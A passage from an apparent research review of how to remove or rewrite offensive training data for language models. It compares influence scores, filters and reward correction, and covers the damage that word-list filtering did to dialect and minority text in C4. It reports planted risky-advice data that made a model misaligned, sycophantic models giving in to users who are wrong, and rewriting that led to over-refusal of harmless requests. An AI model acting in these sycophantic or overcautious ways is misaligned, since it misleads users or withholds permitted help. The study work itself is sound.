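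Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have brought in Llama's own style and biases. The instruction to preserve meaning could also have contributed. For example, a sentence calling women idiots who can't drive might be rewritten to say that women tend to be less capable drivers. This removes the toxicity but keeps the stereotype, leaving something close to a veiled insult. Rewriting offensive text this way could therefore turn abuse that a classifier can find into a veiled form that it can't.

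This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because they replaced an answer with one that taught the opposite lesson, while Llama kept the lesson and changed the tone. The BabyLM experiment also differs from the others. A classifier chose the sentences, so the experiment doesn't test influence scores. It used small models that fill in missing words, and it measured stereotypes, not whether a model writes insults. It is still good evidence that a rewritten text needs to be checked for what it claims as well as for how rude it sounds.

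### When deletion does no better than chance

All of this assumes that the flagged examples caused the behaviour and that the model wouldn't have learned it without them. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, working with Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published results that cast doubt on this. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B that hadn't yet learned to act as a chatbot, using 25,000 examples, about 1% of the usual instruction data. To save computing time, they trained a small set of added parameters and kept the original ones fixed.

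They then looked for seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal views
- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

Researchers ranked the training examples for each behaviour using EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations and a language model judge. They deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number of examples at random. For every behaviour except refusal, deleting the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than random deletion.

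The feelings example is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% that each method ranked highest didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. One weakness is that the judge was told to look mainly for indirect signs, such as deference and hedging, so it may have missed some examples that contained the phrase. A keyword search would have been a useful comparison.

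Deleting examples with the probe made the model cite ethical frameworks less, but that model had hardly learned to act as a chatbot and scored low on the other behaviours too. Anyone testing a repair for offensive language could mistake a similar failure for success, because a model that rambles or ignores the question may also produce fewer insults.

### The same methods on planted data

Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could work when the cause was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made 18.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then let each method delete half the data:

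| Method | Bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge's success fits the point that a good classifier has the advantage when a curator can delete half the data. EK-FAC's result is more worrying because it found more of the bad examples than the activation method did but left twice as many misaligned answers. It must have missed more of the damaging examples, even though picking those out was its strength in Paulo and colleagues' experiments with bad career advice. Together, these results are a good reason to test a ranking on the model in question before trusting it.

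The contrast with the seven behaviours is the main lesson for someone dealing with offensive text. All the methods worked to some degree when the bad examples came from one narrow source and the rest of the data didn't teach the same thing, which is the setup in most tests of removal.

### Behaviour the model already had

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. The behaviours might come from faint signals spread across all the data rather than from a small set of examples. Or the model might already have the behaviours as part of a general idea of how an assistant behaves, and any training that turns it into an assistant brings them out.

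They found some support for the second explanation when they trained the model on coding problems alone. The model still began to lean liberal and present both sides of questions, though coding problems presumably contain little politics. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when they added back the examples that the probe and the judge had ranked highest for refusal. They also tried starting the earlier model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which made it act more like an assistant. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model, again without increasing refusal.

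OLMo had also been trained on similar material before fine-tuning. That earlier stage included Tulu 3, a collection of instructions that the makers of the fine-tuning data later reused. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning data doesn't undo the training on an earlier copy. When Rosser and Lee started from a version of the model without that earlier stage, deletion worked somewhat better, most clearly for the phrase about feelings.

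Correction also failed in one test, where Rosser and Lee removed bold markers from the training data and the model went on using bold just as often. A reader who tried a quick replication reported that removing bold from the right examples did help, and that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding data. With prompts in chat format, the reader also found that the model used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication might have subtle faults, but if it is right, the model learned less of this habit from fine-tuning than it seemed, so deletion had less to remove.

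Other readers objected that the results apply only to fine-tuning, not pretraining, and Rosser and Lee agreed. One reader argued that their two explanations could both be true if small traces of an assistant's personality are spread through the data and each trace strengthens habits the model already has.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* similarly reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly for Gemini models. The traits it examines include negative emotion and confusion about dates.

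*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) traced one such case to an earlier stage of training. A set of preference pairs had taught a model to write crude fan fiction, including a genre in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish (described in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*). The researchers deleted the matching pairs, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the instruction data used before the preference pairs. Other preference pairs about fan fiction may have strengthened what the model had learned from those examples.

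Offensive language could behave like refusal or like bold text. If a polite chatbot starts insulting people after training on a particular forum, it probably learned this from the forum, and deleting the posts has a good chance of working. If it also insults people after training on coding problems alone, something else is the cause, and deleting forum posts will achieve little. It therefore makes sense to test training on an unrelated slice of the data before spending money on ranking. The test can also save the cost of retraining, which took more time and money than ranking in Rosser and Lee's project.

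### When the lesson is everywhere

Blank and colleagues' data fits the first explanation, a faint signal spread across many examples. They searched the full preference dataset for cases of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. Only 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact, and none taught the model to give in. The accepted answers also weren't more agreeable than the rejected ones. Yet the more often the model that wrote the accepted answers gave in to users, relative to the model that wrote the rejected ones, the more often the trained model gave in too.

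They tried Goodfire's probe on this problem and deleted up to 60,000 pairs, with little effect. This makes sense, because 75,000 random pairs from the half of the data that had most raised the rate of giving in were enough to produce the same rate as the full dataset. Coalson and colleagues may have had the same difficulty when they tried to reduce toxicity by deleting documents.

Swapping would probably change the model more than deletion here, but it would be a bad idea. If 125,000 pairs each push the model slightly towards giving in, deleting 60,000 leaves 65,000, which is still almost enough for the full effect. Swapping 60,000 leaves 65,000 pushing one way and 60,000 the other, so they nearly cancel. But everything else the model learns from the pairs would nearly cancel too, including how to write a better answer. Swapping is only safe when the bad lesson is the main difference between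 the two answers, as it was in many of Goodfire's top pairs.

Blank and colleagues recommend taking the accepted and rejected answers from models that give in about equally often. For offensive language, the equivalent would be checking how rude each source model is before using its answers. If the accepted answers come from a ruder model than the rejected ones, training could make a chatbot ruder even if no single answer contains an insult. Nobody seems to have tested this for rudeness, but Goodfire's success with dropping four source models makes it worth trying.

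### Correcting the reward

Changing what the training rewards is another way to teach the opposite lesson, and it leaves the examples as they are. In preference training, each answer has an implied reward *r*, and training raises the reward of accepted answers above that of rejected ones. Bhalla and colleagues subtract a second score:

$$r'=r-\lambda s$$

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted trait, as judged from the model's activations, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If accepted answers are often insulting, subtracting the score lets the model fit the data without becoming more insulting. A larger λ pushes the model toward being less insulting. Adding the score instead encourages the trait.

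They tested this on preference data that had made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Deleting examples could only prevent that effect, while adjusting the reward could also strengthen refusals beyond what the data supported. Reward adjustment was the only method that strengthened refusals fairly consistently without making the models refuse more harmless requests. This is better than the heavy over-refusal in Luo and colleagues' experiment, though the models and tests were different.

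The method needs examples of the target behavior in the data. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in general, they found few clear examples of it in the preference pairs. Raising λ returned the model's sycophancy to roughly its level before preference training, which was already high. Raising λ further damaged the model's general abilities without reducing sycophancy.

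## What removal does to a model's grasp of sensitive subjects

Insults share most of their words and subjects with harmless writing. A woman describing abuse she received at work will often quote it. News reports repeat what a defendant shouted at his victim, people arguing against a racist claim usually restate it first, and advice on safe sex contains words that appear on most lists of obscenities. Some people use slurs for their own group in a friendly way. A filter or ranking aimed at insults can pick up all these texts. A model trained without them may learn less about a subject or group, or process a dialect less well.

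### Why harmless texts end up near insults

HarmFormer, the classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, was correct for 59% of the pages it flagged as harmful for hate and violence. Across all kinds of harm, most of its false positives were pages that reported an incident without endorsing it.

Pages that discuss hate are also far more common than pages that promote it. In FineWeb, a large web collection, about 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence and 3.5% discuss it. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the hateful pages and wrongly flags only 10% of the pages that discuss hate. Out of 100,000 pages, it would flag 240 hateful ones and 350 news reports, histories and other pages that only discuss hate, so 59% of the deleted pages would be harmless.

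Influence scores can also wrongly flag refusals to produce offensive language and quotations of it. An exact score would at least rank refusals low, but it could still rank quotations high. A language model trained on a court report learns to predict every word of it, including the slur that the defendant used, so the training makes the slur a little more likely. The model also learns from the report who says such things and what happens to them, but a score for the slur doesn't measure that. More accurate scores therefore wouldn't solve this problem, and somebody still has to read the flagged texts.

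### What a word list removed from C4

The best-documented case of over-removal involves a much cruder tool than influence scores. C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, excludes every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities and slurs. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped the word-list filter. The filter had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, which is 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others.

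They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample of 50 such pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. So most of the sampled pages were the sort the list was meant to remove, but the rest were a real loss.

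The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than in others. A dialect classifier, trained on tweets, assigned each page to a variety of English. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. After filtering, African American English accounted for 0.07% of C4.

These dialect figures are less reliable than they look. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English read C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the pages, and the share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore covers a mixture of pages in the dialect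 and pages about rap. The direction of the figures is probably right, though, because Deas and colleagues also counted grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", and all of them became rarer after filtering.

A count of pages also doesn't measure their quality. The native speakers thought that about half of the C4 texts with features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The speakers also judged that a quarter of the dialect texts left after filtering reinforced stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones. A curator who keeps every page that looks like African American English could easily teach a model a caricature of it.

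### Do newer filters do better?

Deas and colleagues ran 16 more recent filters for language, toxicity or general quality on web pages from another collection. Thirteen of them were more likely to remove pages in African American English than pages in white-aligned English. The dialect classifier had chosen these pages too, so the same doubt applies. In a second test, on texts known to be from speech, songs or tweets, most filters favored transcripts of natural speech over song lyrics or tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, so a curator who wants them will probably have to seek them out.

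*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight ways of selecting or filtering data. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* similarly criticizes developers who say they filter for safety for not explaining how they do it, how much data they remove, or how filtering affects the model's abilities. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the filters behind most commercial models have C4's faults.

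Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters themselves on web pages from August 2024. They looked up the people named on the pages in a database and recorded each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the filters removed:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
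|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, 0.8 or higher | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The toxicity filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, in some cases two to four times as often. But they removed less than 5% of the mentions of any group, and losses of that size may not matter much to a model. Part of the gap comes from pornographic pages, which many curators would be happy to lose. According to the paper's 2025 version, the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among their five most common occupations in the data.

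What gets removed depends heavily on the filter. The most common matches for the list of hate terms included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so it would catch histories of slavery and wedding announcements. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble those Reddit users link to, discarded 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that other filters flagged as harmful. It therefore left the data more toxic than before, even though it removed far more text than any toxicity filter.

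### Decoding methods and filtered training data

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, doubled perplexity on tweets in white-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With another method, GeDi, at its strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400.

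These numbers are weak evidence about removal, because neither method changes the training data. Both push the model away from toxic words while it is writing. The third method, which generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic, also leaves the data unchanged. Only the fourth resembles removal. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on comments that people had labelled harmless. This model's perplexity also rose more on African American English and on mentions of minorities. Crowdworkers judged it as fluent as the original, unlike the other three, but all four tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English. That test used 50 prompts per dialect. GPT-2 had already been trained on plenty of toxic text, so this isn't the same as training without it.

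Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did train models from scratch on filtered data. They removed C4 documents above three different Perspective scores and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each remaining set. In the table, the second column is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt is toxic, and the last two columns give the model's loss on the least and most toxic web text:

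| Documents kept | Toxic continuation | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 57% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 22% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The lightest filter hardly changed the loss on ordinary text, but it caused more than half of the total rise in loss on toxic text. Some of that rise is intended, though "toxic text" here means text with a high Perspective score, which includes a lot of harmless dialect and harmless mentions of gay people.

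The damage was uneven, and it was worse for text associated with women and some minorities. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about actresses. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Tweets in African American English started with a much higher loss than white-aligned tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

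The strictest filter also made the model's internal representations less useful for recognising toxic text. A classifier built on them had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.73, compared with 0.78 before filtering. This decline is modest given that the filter removed 78% of the training documents.

### What filtered models get wrong

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) tested more kinds of filter by training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Removing more of the toxic text made a model's output less toxic but also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, even after further training on that task. On every identification test, the best model was one whose training data excluded the least toxic documents.

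Toxicity filtering also lowered most scores on question-answering tests that had nothing to do with toxicity. The averages below are relative to a model trained on all of C4:

| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic (light filter) | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic (strict filter) | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality (light filter) | 91% | +2.5% |
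| Lowest quality (strict filter) | 73% | +1.2% |

Longpre and colleagues say the decline may be due to having less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the strict quality filter removed slightly more data and the scores went up. But they didn't train a model on a random 76% of C4, which would have been the fairest comparison, and they trained each model only once.

A better explanation may be that toxicity filters remove useful writing. In the Pile, the other collection studied, documents with high toxicity scores were 3.5 times as long as average. Books contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also scored high for quality. A novel with one violent quarrel can still teach a model a great deal about English, but a filter that works on whole documents discards the entire book.

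Some evidence favors removal. Dropping toxic sentences reduced stereotyping in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment, and the smaller corpus didn't explain the improvement. Anthropic found no significant decline on code, prose or MMLU (a broad exam of school and university subjects) after filtering out weapons information. But weapons information is a narrow target with few everyday uses, and none of those tests would show whether a model had become worse at understanding a dialect. All the models in this part are small by current standards. A much larger model, trained on far more text, might learn a dialect adequately from what remains, but nobody seems to have tested this.

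### Does this apply to influence scores?

A limited search found no study that measures how well a model understands dialects, groups or sensitive subjects after training examples are removed by influence score. Coalson and colleagues removed data this way, but they reported toxicity and fluency, not results for particular groups. The evidence on filters can therefore only suggest what effect this kind of removal would have.

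One reason for optimism is that influence-based removal usually deletes much less. Pan and colleagues deleted 100 of about 41,800 conversations, or 0.24%, whereas the lightest filter that Welbl and colleagues used removed 15% of documents. A small deletion can still do serious harm to a small group, however. If a curator deletes a share *r* of the corpus, and a group accounts for a share *g* of the corpus and *s* of the deleted texts, the group loses

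$$\text{share of the group's texts lost}=\frac{r\,s}{g}$$

African American English accounts for 0.07% of the pages in C4. If a curator deletes a representative 0.1% of C4, the dialect loses 0.1% of its pages. But if 14% of the deleted pages are in the dialect, it loses a fifth of its pages, and no general test of the model would detect the change.

Whether the deleted texts are typical depends largely on the test items. Curators often choose these with a toxicity classifier, although the influence score itself doesn't use one. If the classifier marks harmless posts in African American English as toxic, and the curator uses them as examples of insults, texts that taught the model the dialect will rank high, so the list can be biased even when the scores are accurate. It is safer to start with twenty or a hundred insults that people have read and confirmed than with thousands that nobody has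 read.

Influence scores also have an advantage over word lists because they depend on what the model learns from a text. In Pan and colleagues' occupation experiment, removing texts by similarity widened the gap between men and women, while removing them by influence narrowed it slightly. But each deletion could do more harm when texts are chosen for their large effect on the model, since a model that learned a lot about insults from a text may have learned a lot about other things from it too.

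A curator can estimate that cost with the same method. Besides the insults, one collects harmless texts that the model should continue to handle well, such as dialect posts, testimony and health advice, and scores the training texts against these too. With mean test gradients for the two sets, the combined score is

$$\text{score}(z)=\big(\bar g_{\text{insults}}-\mu\,\bar g_{\text{coverage}}\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

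where μ sets how much coverage matters. Suppose a victim's testimony and a hateful rant both score 4 on the insults, but the testimony scores 5 on the coverage set and the rant scores 1. With μ = 0.5, the testimony falls to 1.5 and the rant only to 3.5. This is the subtraction that Coalson and colleagues use, except that the harmless texts come from the groups and subjects most at risk. Nobody appears to have tested it for this purpose, and since influence scores often predict the effects of deletion poorly, it would be a way to choose texts for review and not a substitute for testing the new model.

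### Correction can narrow coverage too

Correcting a training text instead of discarding it doesn't guarantee that the model will still discuss the subject. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, rewriting answers as refusals made a model decline many more harmless requests on one test. A model that refuses may know the answer, but it helps the person asking no more than a model that never learned it.

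A model is most likely to learn to refuse any question that mentions a group when the examples rewritten as refusals mention the same few groups. Suppose the flagged data include 1,000 offensive answers to questions about Muslims, and the rest of the data has only 500 ordinary answers to such questions. If the curator turns all 1,000 into refusals, two-thirds of the examples that mention Muslims now end in a refusal, and the model may learn to refuse whenever the word appears. Adding 2,000 ordinary answers would reduce the share to 29%. Xu and colleagues recount a similar problem with Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could talk about Christianity but not about Islam.

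A good answer would often be a better correction than a refusal. If someone asks why a joke about Muslims is offensive and the original answer repeats the joke with relish, the corrected answer should explain the stereotype behind the joke.

Rewriting ordinary text has drawbacks too. A language model told to make a post polite may also turn "he running" into "he is running", which removes the dialect just as deletion would. If it replaces the quoted insult in a victim's testimony with "he was rude to me", the testimony no longer shows what was said. For detectors, a wrong label can have much the same effect as over-refusal. Flipping labels without reading the posts made Han and Tsvetkov's detector flag many more harmless ones. If many such posts are by or about minorities, a forum that uses the detector to protect those groups will silence them.

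### Checks before retraining

Before deleting anything, the curator can compare the share of texts that each group and dialect would lose, which requires no training. In C4, the removal rate for African American English was nearly seven times the rate for white-aligned English. With a gap that large, the curators should have paused the project until someone had read a sample.

Because dialect classifiers are so unreliable, people who speak the dialect need to read a few hundred of the texts marked for deletion and sort them into those that insult, those that quote or discuss an insult, and those that do neither. If 60 of 200 are testimony or news, the share in the whole list is probably between 24% and 36%, which is precise enough to show that the list needs more work. The same readers can judge whether the dialect texts that would remain are natural or a caricature.

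### Checks on the new model

After retraining, the curator should measure the loss on harmless text in each dialect. It is best to use pairs of messages with the same meaning in two dialects, as Xu and colleagues did. Since most models start out worse on African American English, what matters is how much the gap has grown:

$$D=(L'_{A}-L_{A})-(L'_{W}-L_{W})$$

Here *L* is the loss before the change and *L′* is the loss after it. *A* stands for African American English and *W* for white-aligned English. If the loss rises from 5.53 to 5.80 on *A* and from 4.77 to 4.87 on *W*, then *D* is 0.17, so the model has worsened more for speakers of African American English.

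A large *D* is bad news, but a small one isn't proof that all is well. Welbl and colleagues show why with a model whose outputs pass through a filter. Suppose the filter lets through at least a share ε of texts of every kind. Then the probability of any text falls to no less than ε times what it was, so for a text of *n* tokens the loss per token rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

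If the filter blocks 99% of texts about actresses, ε is 0.01, and for texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.046. The loss would barely change, even though the system would write about actresses roughly a hundredth as often as before. Filtering the training data can hide a similar bias, so it is worth sampling several thousand ordinary outputs from the old and new models and counting how often each mentions the groups in question.

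Automatic toxicity scores are an unreliable measure of those outputs. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the texts that Perspective labeled toxic from Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered model. Perspective also labeled that model's continuations of African American English prompts toxic more often than its continuations of white-aligned prompts, but human judges found no clear difference.

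The next test should check whether the model can still recognise abuse. It should include open and veiled insults, as well as harmless texts that resemble them, such as a complaint about racism. A model that flags both the insults and the complaint has learned to recognise the subject, but not to distinguish abuse from harmless discussion of it.

General exams are too broad to reveal gaps in sensitive subjects, so the curator needs factual questions on those subjects. These could cover what a slur in an old novel meant to its first readers, how a particular propaganda campaign worked, or how people can protect themselves from HIV. The curator should count wrong answers and refusals separately, because a model may refuse a question it could have answered correctly.

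Testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts that ask the same question about different groups. If the model explains the history of prejudice against Catholics but declines to do so for Jews, the change to the training data has taught it to avoid a word. With 400 prompts and a refusal rate of 10%, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so smaller tests will miss all but large changes. Someone should also read the answers, because a model can answer a question without saying anything useful.

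All of these results need a comparison with random deletion, since any model trained on less data may do slightly worse. The random set should match the flagged one in amount of text, not just in number of documents. The pages that the word list removed from C4 averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, so deleting the same number of random pages would have removed less than a third as much text. If random deletion does the same damage, the model needs more data of any kind. If only the targeted deletion does, the curator should put back the testimony, news and dialect texts that the ranking flagged, or find similar ones.

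These comparisons require several training runs. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that developers often can't afford to retrain a large model for every choice of data. They usually test on small models instead. This is a reasonable first step for checking coverage, but a small model may struggle with a rare dialect whatever the curator does. If it does poorly there, curators should test a larger model before abandoning the change.
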